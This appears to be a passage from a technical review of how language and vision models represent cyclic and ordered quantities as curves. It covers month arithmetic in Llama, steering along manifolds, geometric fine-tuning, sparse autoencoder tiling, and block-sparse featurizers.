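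Llama does use circles to compute the sum, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 are both at 144 degrees, so the angle gives the last digit. On the circle with period 20, they are at 72 and 252 degrees, which helps to determine the tens digit. The researchers located the circles using ordinary addition, but changing the angles also changed Llama's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to increase the radius tenfold to do this, which suggests that the circles are only part of what later layers use.

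In layer 18, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened earlier, at the token for the starting day or month. But they change how the month circle should be interpreted. The circle represents the month named in the question, and a general mechanism does the addition. A researcher who inferred clock arithmetic from the circle would have been right that the model uses the plane but wrong about the algorithm. The finding covers one model and questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts a sum of 14 into February.

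### Along the curve or straight across

Gurnee and colleagues replaced one point on the counting curve with another, which left open whether a straight path through the same space would work as well. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared curved and straight paths directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four letters after m?" The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities. A model that answers "Friday" usually gives a little probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for weekdays form a loop as well.

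Distances along the first curve closely match distances along the second, and straight-line distances between activations match them less well. To test whether the relation is causal, Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the activation with each of 50 points on the way from one answer to another. They measured how far the resulting outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs:

E = ∫ minᵩ [−log Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t) qᵢ)] dt

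Here p(t) is the output distribution at point t on the path, and the minimum is taken over all distributions q on the curve of normal outputs. The bracketed expression is zero when p and q are identical.

| Task | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Departure E, along the curve | Departure E, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
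| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal than steering along the straight path. Probability moved in order from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours. An ideal circle illustrates the difficulty, because the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day has a strong signal.

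This is the best evidence so far that the shape matters, but the test gives the curve an advantage. The researchers built the curve to pass through the average activation for every intermediate answer, while the straight line misses those averages. Comparing the curve with a chain of short straight segments from each day to the next would be a stricter test, and would show whether the bend between neighbouring values makes any difference. Layer 28 is also close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, where one would expect activations to resemble outputs.

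A reverse test partly addresses the first worry. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for age, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

The method also needs a label for every activation and an order for the labels. To fit the curve, the researchers must already know that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. They acknowledge that more abstract concepts, such as refusal or sycophancy, may not have such a simple geometry or one that shows up as directly in the next word.

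### Training only the shape

If a model makes mistakes because its circles and helices are untidy, tidying them should help. Todd and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with a loss that never looks at the model's output:

L = L_mean + λ L_spread

The first term pulls the average activation for each value towards an ideal position. The second controls how widely individual activations scatter around that average. For month questions, the ideal positions lay on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 in layer 18, for both the starting month and the number to be added. For line breaks they lay on a helix in layer 5, with count n at

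(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), n/T)

up to rotation and scale. Training covered month sums up to 24 and lines up to 150 characters, and the tests went up to 96 and 300. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model in the ordinary way, on correct outputs. They also copied the tidied activations back into the original model, changing only the circles or the helix.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Month questions correct | Average line-break error (characters) |
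|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Training on geometry only | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Original with tidied geometry copied in | 37.3% | 12.9 |

Training on the geometry alone, with a loss that involves no outputs, matched ordinary fine-tuning on months and achieved about two-thirds of its improvement on line breaks. When there were five or more earlier lines to learn from, the two methods' line-break errors differed by only about 0.4 characters. These results would be hard to explain if the circles and the helix had nothing to do with the tasks.

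The last row of the table suggests that the tidier shape did not cause the better answers, because the original model barely improved when given that shape. The fit to the ideal helix also suggests this. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best line breaks but hardly changed the fit (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73), while geometric training raised R² to 0.93 and gave worse line breaks than ordinary fine-tuning did.

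The geometric loss acts at one layer, so it cannot have altered any weights after that layer. The improvement must therefore come from changes in the activations passed to later layers, and nearly all of it seems to come from changes outside the shape that the researchers trained. On the month task, copying the 16 directions in which the original and fine-tuned activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

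Work by Feucht and colleagues suggests one reason why tidier circles might not be enough. When Llama gave a wrong month, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month, and a cleaner representation of the inputs would not fix that step. The labels may also matter, because the geometric loss supplies the true character count at each token, though it never shows the model a correct line break. Learning to track the count more accurately could help whether the target is a helix or a straight line.

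## What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

The experiments on open models all started from a variable the researchers already knew, such as the month or the day of the week. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find variables that nobody thought to look for. But its dictionary contains only fixed directions, so the SAE has to combine several of them to rebuild a curve. The number of directions it needs matters for interpretability, and so does whether a person inspecting them one at a time would notice that they belong to a curve.

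### Finer and finer tiles

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Four features are enough to reconstruct the circle, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. When the SAEs had more features, training produced a tiling in which each feature was active only on its own arc. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of tiles.

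Adding more directions around the circle lowers the loss by reducing the penalty on activity, but a researcher learns nothing more about the circle from them. With n evenly spaced directions, rebuilding a point halfway between two neighbours exactly requires both of them, with activities that add up to 1/cos(π/n). This total is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24, compared with 1 for a single direction pointing straight at the point.

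Those extra tiles could have represented other concepts. Suppose that concept i is present in a share pᵢ of activations, and that Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when nᵢ SAE features represent it. Michaud and colleagues treat training as the problem of dividing N features so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

This assumes that each SAE feature serves only one concept and that the concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, which is only roughly true of real networks. If every concept is a single direction, the best dictionary gives one feature to each of the N most common concepts, and a larger dictionary also covers rarer ones.

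For curves, they assume that the loss falls gradually, as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum, an extra feature must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts that the SAE covers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common curves take up a fixed share of the features no matter how large the dictionary is, and coverage grows only as N^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger covers only about five times as many concepts. Even one curve can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a curve, with β far below α, an SAE with 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts.

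Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They found a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the scaling laws of language models suggest an α between 0.07 and 0.34, though only through a link they call highly speculative. With those values, real SAEs would behave this way. They also infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1 + α) in their formula, which would make α negative.

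Their best reason for optimism is that tiling stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. The loss then levelled off at about two features per dimension. A likely explanation is that an SAE feature fires when the activation passes a threshold along one direction. A threshold of 0.9 picks out an arc of 52 degrees at radius 1, an arc of 127 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5, so one feature cannot be a narrow tile at every radius. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle does vary in radius. Extreme tiling would also leave many SAE features pointing in almost the same direction, but few of the working features in the Gemma Scope SAEs do.

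Michaud and colleagues were unsure what would happen with curves that ripple through many dimensions, as the character count does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues checked that case and found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the count with very similar, gradually widening ranges. They suspect that the start of the line acts as an anchor. This similarity across dictionaries is good evidence against runaway tiling, because the count is active on almost every token and so should attract extra features if any curve does. They did see some splitting, with three features covering the same range of roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at every line width, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of the line. These features divide the range by a second variable rather than cutting the count into shorter stretches.

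### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how an SAE of a given size divides up a curve and distinguished three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs the whole curve. A circle needs two features, whose intensities vary like a cosine and a sine. In *shattering*, each feature covers its own arc and rarely fires with the others, as if there were one feature for Monday and another for Tuesday. In *dilution*, several overlapping features fire at every point, and the set changes gradually around the circle. The SAE then uses far more than two features in total, and none has a clear role. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

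The standard for capture is strict. Feature activations in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three features unless the SAE's offset shifts it. Having slightly more features than embedding dimensions is therefore not a sign of tiling.

They also proved that capture follows from accurate reconstruction when the dictionary contains k directions that span the curve's k-dimensional subspace and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary stays below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. A dictionary that tiles a circle with 24 directions far exceeds the limit, since neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search for the best directions, so it shows what a dictionary makes possible but doesn't predict what a trained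 SAE will do.

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 known shapes, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed the shapes at random orientations in 128 dimensions and made each data point by adding points from four of them. They then trained 512-feature SAEs that kept only the k most active features on each input, with k from 3 to 25.

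The SAEs shattered the shapes when k was low, captured them at intermediate values, and showed dilution at high ones. The best value of k is less clear, because small groups of features rebuilt the shapes best near k = 4, but the groups were easiest to tell apart at about 8 to 16. The shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them should need about ten directions, which favours the higher range. In a real network, nobody knows how many concepts are active or how many dimensions each one has, so there is no obvious way to choose k.

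The test on a real network used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and five SAE designs, with dictionaries 8 or 16 times as large as the activation vector. The shapes came from weekdays, years, temperatures, colours and several other variables. For each shape, the researchers added SAE features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the group reconstructed the shape. On average, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of features was well above the embedding dimension, as dilution predicts.

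Individual features still made sense. On the curve for years, many features responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher would not learn from either that the model has a temperature scale.

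Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another and found that their directions matched poorly, though their patterns of activity on any given curve matched well. The stable tiling that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku may therefore depend on the SAE's design as much as on the model, since they changed the size of the dictionary but not its basic design.

### Regrouping the pieces

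If a curve is scattered over many features, researchers can try to reassemble it by finding out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The number Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Capture should produce positive links, shattering should produce negative links, and dilution should produce a mixture. A clustering algorithm then searches for groups of features with strong links of either sign, and the researchers keep the groups whose activity is low-dimensional.

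An older method groups features that point in similar directions. It can work, and Engels and colleagues used it to search for circles in GPT-2. But two features that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and tiles on opposite sides of it point in opposite directions. In a test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, similarity of direction failed to separate the groups. The Ising links separated them cleanly, but so did a simpler measure of how often one feature fires when another does. The test is weak evidence on whether the Ising model's performance justifies its added complexity, because it used only nine features, which the researchers had picked using labels.

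On a full Llama SAE, the method recovered colours, temperature and political bias without labels. It also found an unfamiliar curve that tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several concepts blur the links between groups, and the links are least consistent under dilution, the pattern they found in Llama.

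### Two descriptions or one?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the count features and the count curve as two true descriptions of the same thing. Activations rebuilt from only the ten count features follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The computation can also be described in two ways, either as a boundary head rotating a curve or as a list of how strongly each count feature interacts with each line-width feature. With ten features on each side, the list could have a hundred entries, while the geometric description needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

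The researchers also credit the features with making the discovery possible, although dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines until they were tested on text with controlled line widths. The geometric description took much more work, and it was feasible because character counts have an obvious numerical scale. It is less clear how to draw the curve for a concept without one.

Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that geometric objects should replace directions as the basic unit of interpretability. They also argue that tiling would explain several common complaints about SAEs. On their account, retraining gives different features because a curve can be tiled in many ways, steering with one feature is unreliable because it pushes activations off the curve, and automatic labels mislead because they describe only fragments of the curve. Their comparison of SAE designs supports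 the first explanation. The other two are plausible but need direct tests.

The two groups disagree more about what to do next than about the evidence. Both accept that an SAE preserves the curve but makes it hard to see. If researchers could find whole curves without labels, they could avoid the complexity tax.

### Making the unit larger

One way to do this is to let features be curved functions of the activation. *Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses quadratic features. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, (u·x)² + (v·x)² is constant on any circle centered at the origin in their plane, so a single quadratic feature could respond to the whole circle.

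Block-sparse featurizers, from a team at Goodfire, keep the decoder linear but replace single directions with small subspaces. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start with a linear encoder, as in an SAE, and divide its outputs into blocks of b numbers. They compute the length of each block, keep the k longest blocks and set the rest to zero. Each remaining block z_g then multiplies its own set of b directions, D_g, and the decoder adds up the results:

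x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

Training minimises the reconstruction error. With b = 1, this is an SAE that keeps the k strongest features, except that activations can be negative.

For a circle, a block of two numbers can hold (r cos θ, r sin θ). The length of this vector is r at every angle, so the same block stays active all the way round. The length gives the intensity of the concept and the angle gives its value. The two numbers must be able to go negative, because a ReLU would confine the block to a quarter of the plane. The axes inside a block are arbitrary because rotating them need not change the output, so researchers have to interpret the block as a whole.

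In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tested three versions of their method on artificial sums of known shapes. These versions rebuilt the individual shapes with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE. The comparison favored the SAE in one respect, because it could use its best group of directions, as many as there were in a block. But the data followed the sum-of-manifolds formula from which the method was derived, so a better score for blocks was to be expected.

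The true features behind real activations are unknown, so for DINOv3, a vision model, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Many of those bits specify which features are active. Choosing 20 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, whereas choosing 60 directions out of 30,000 takes about 620. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. However, this count treats every combination of SAE features as equally likely. If the features for a curve fire in predictable groups, a better code could use those groups to narrow the gap.

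Each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but the average block in DINOv3 used only about three. This suggests that many visual concepts need more than one direction, but it doesn't show that they are curves, because a shapeless cloud of points in three dimensions would give the same number.

The clearest example of a curve comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with neurons that detect curved lines at particular orientations. Each neuron or SAE feature covers only some orientations, but one block responded to all of them. As the researchers rotated a curved line through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the output's variance, respectively. The second wave repeats every 180 degrees, which would explain why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated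 by 180 degrees.

These successes are in vision, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would not work well for language or video. But the weekday circle and the counting curve, which prompted much of this work, are in language models.

Blocks have had mixed results in robotics. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with SAEs in MolmoAct2, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers tried to redirect the robot from one to the other by editing as few features as possible. They measured the effect of replacing the original activations, then scored each edit by how much of that effect it reproduced in new scenes.

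| Information edited | Blocks edited | Effect reproduced by blocks | SAE features edited | Effect reproduced by SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Image of the scene | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Location of the target | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

Blocks leave a researcher with fewer features to interpret, but each block contains three numbers. Editing 20.4 blocks changes about 61 numbers, while the SAE edit changes 36 and reproduced more of the effect. Single blocks did predict variables such as the position of the robot's gripper better than single SAE features, though predicting from three numbers is easier than predicting from one.
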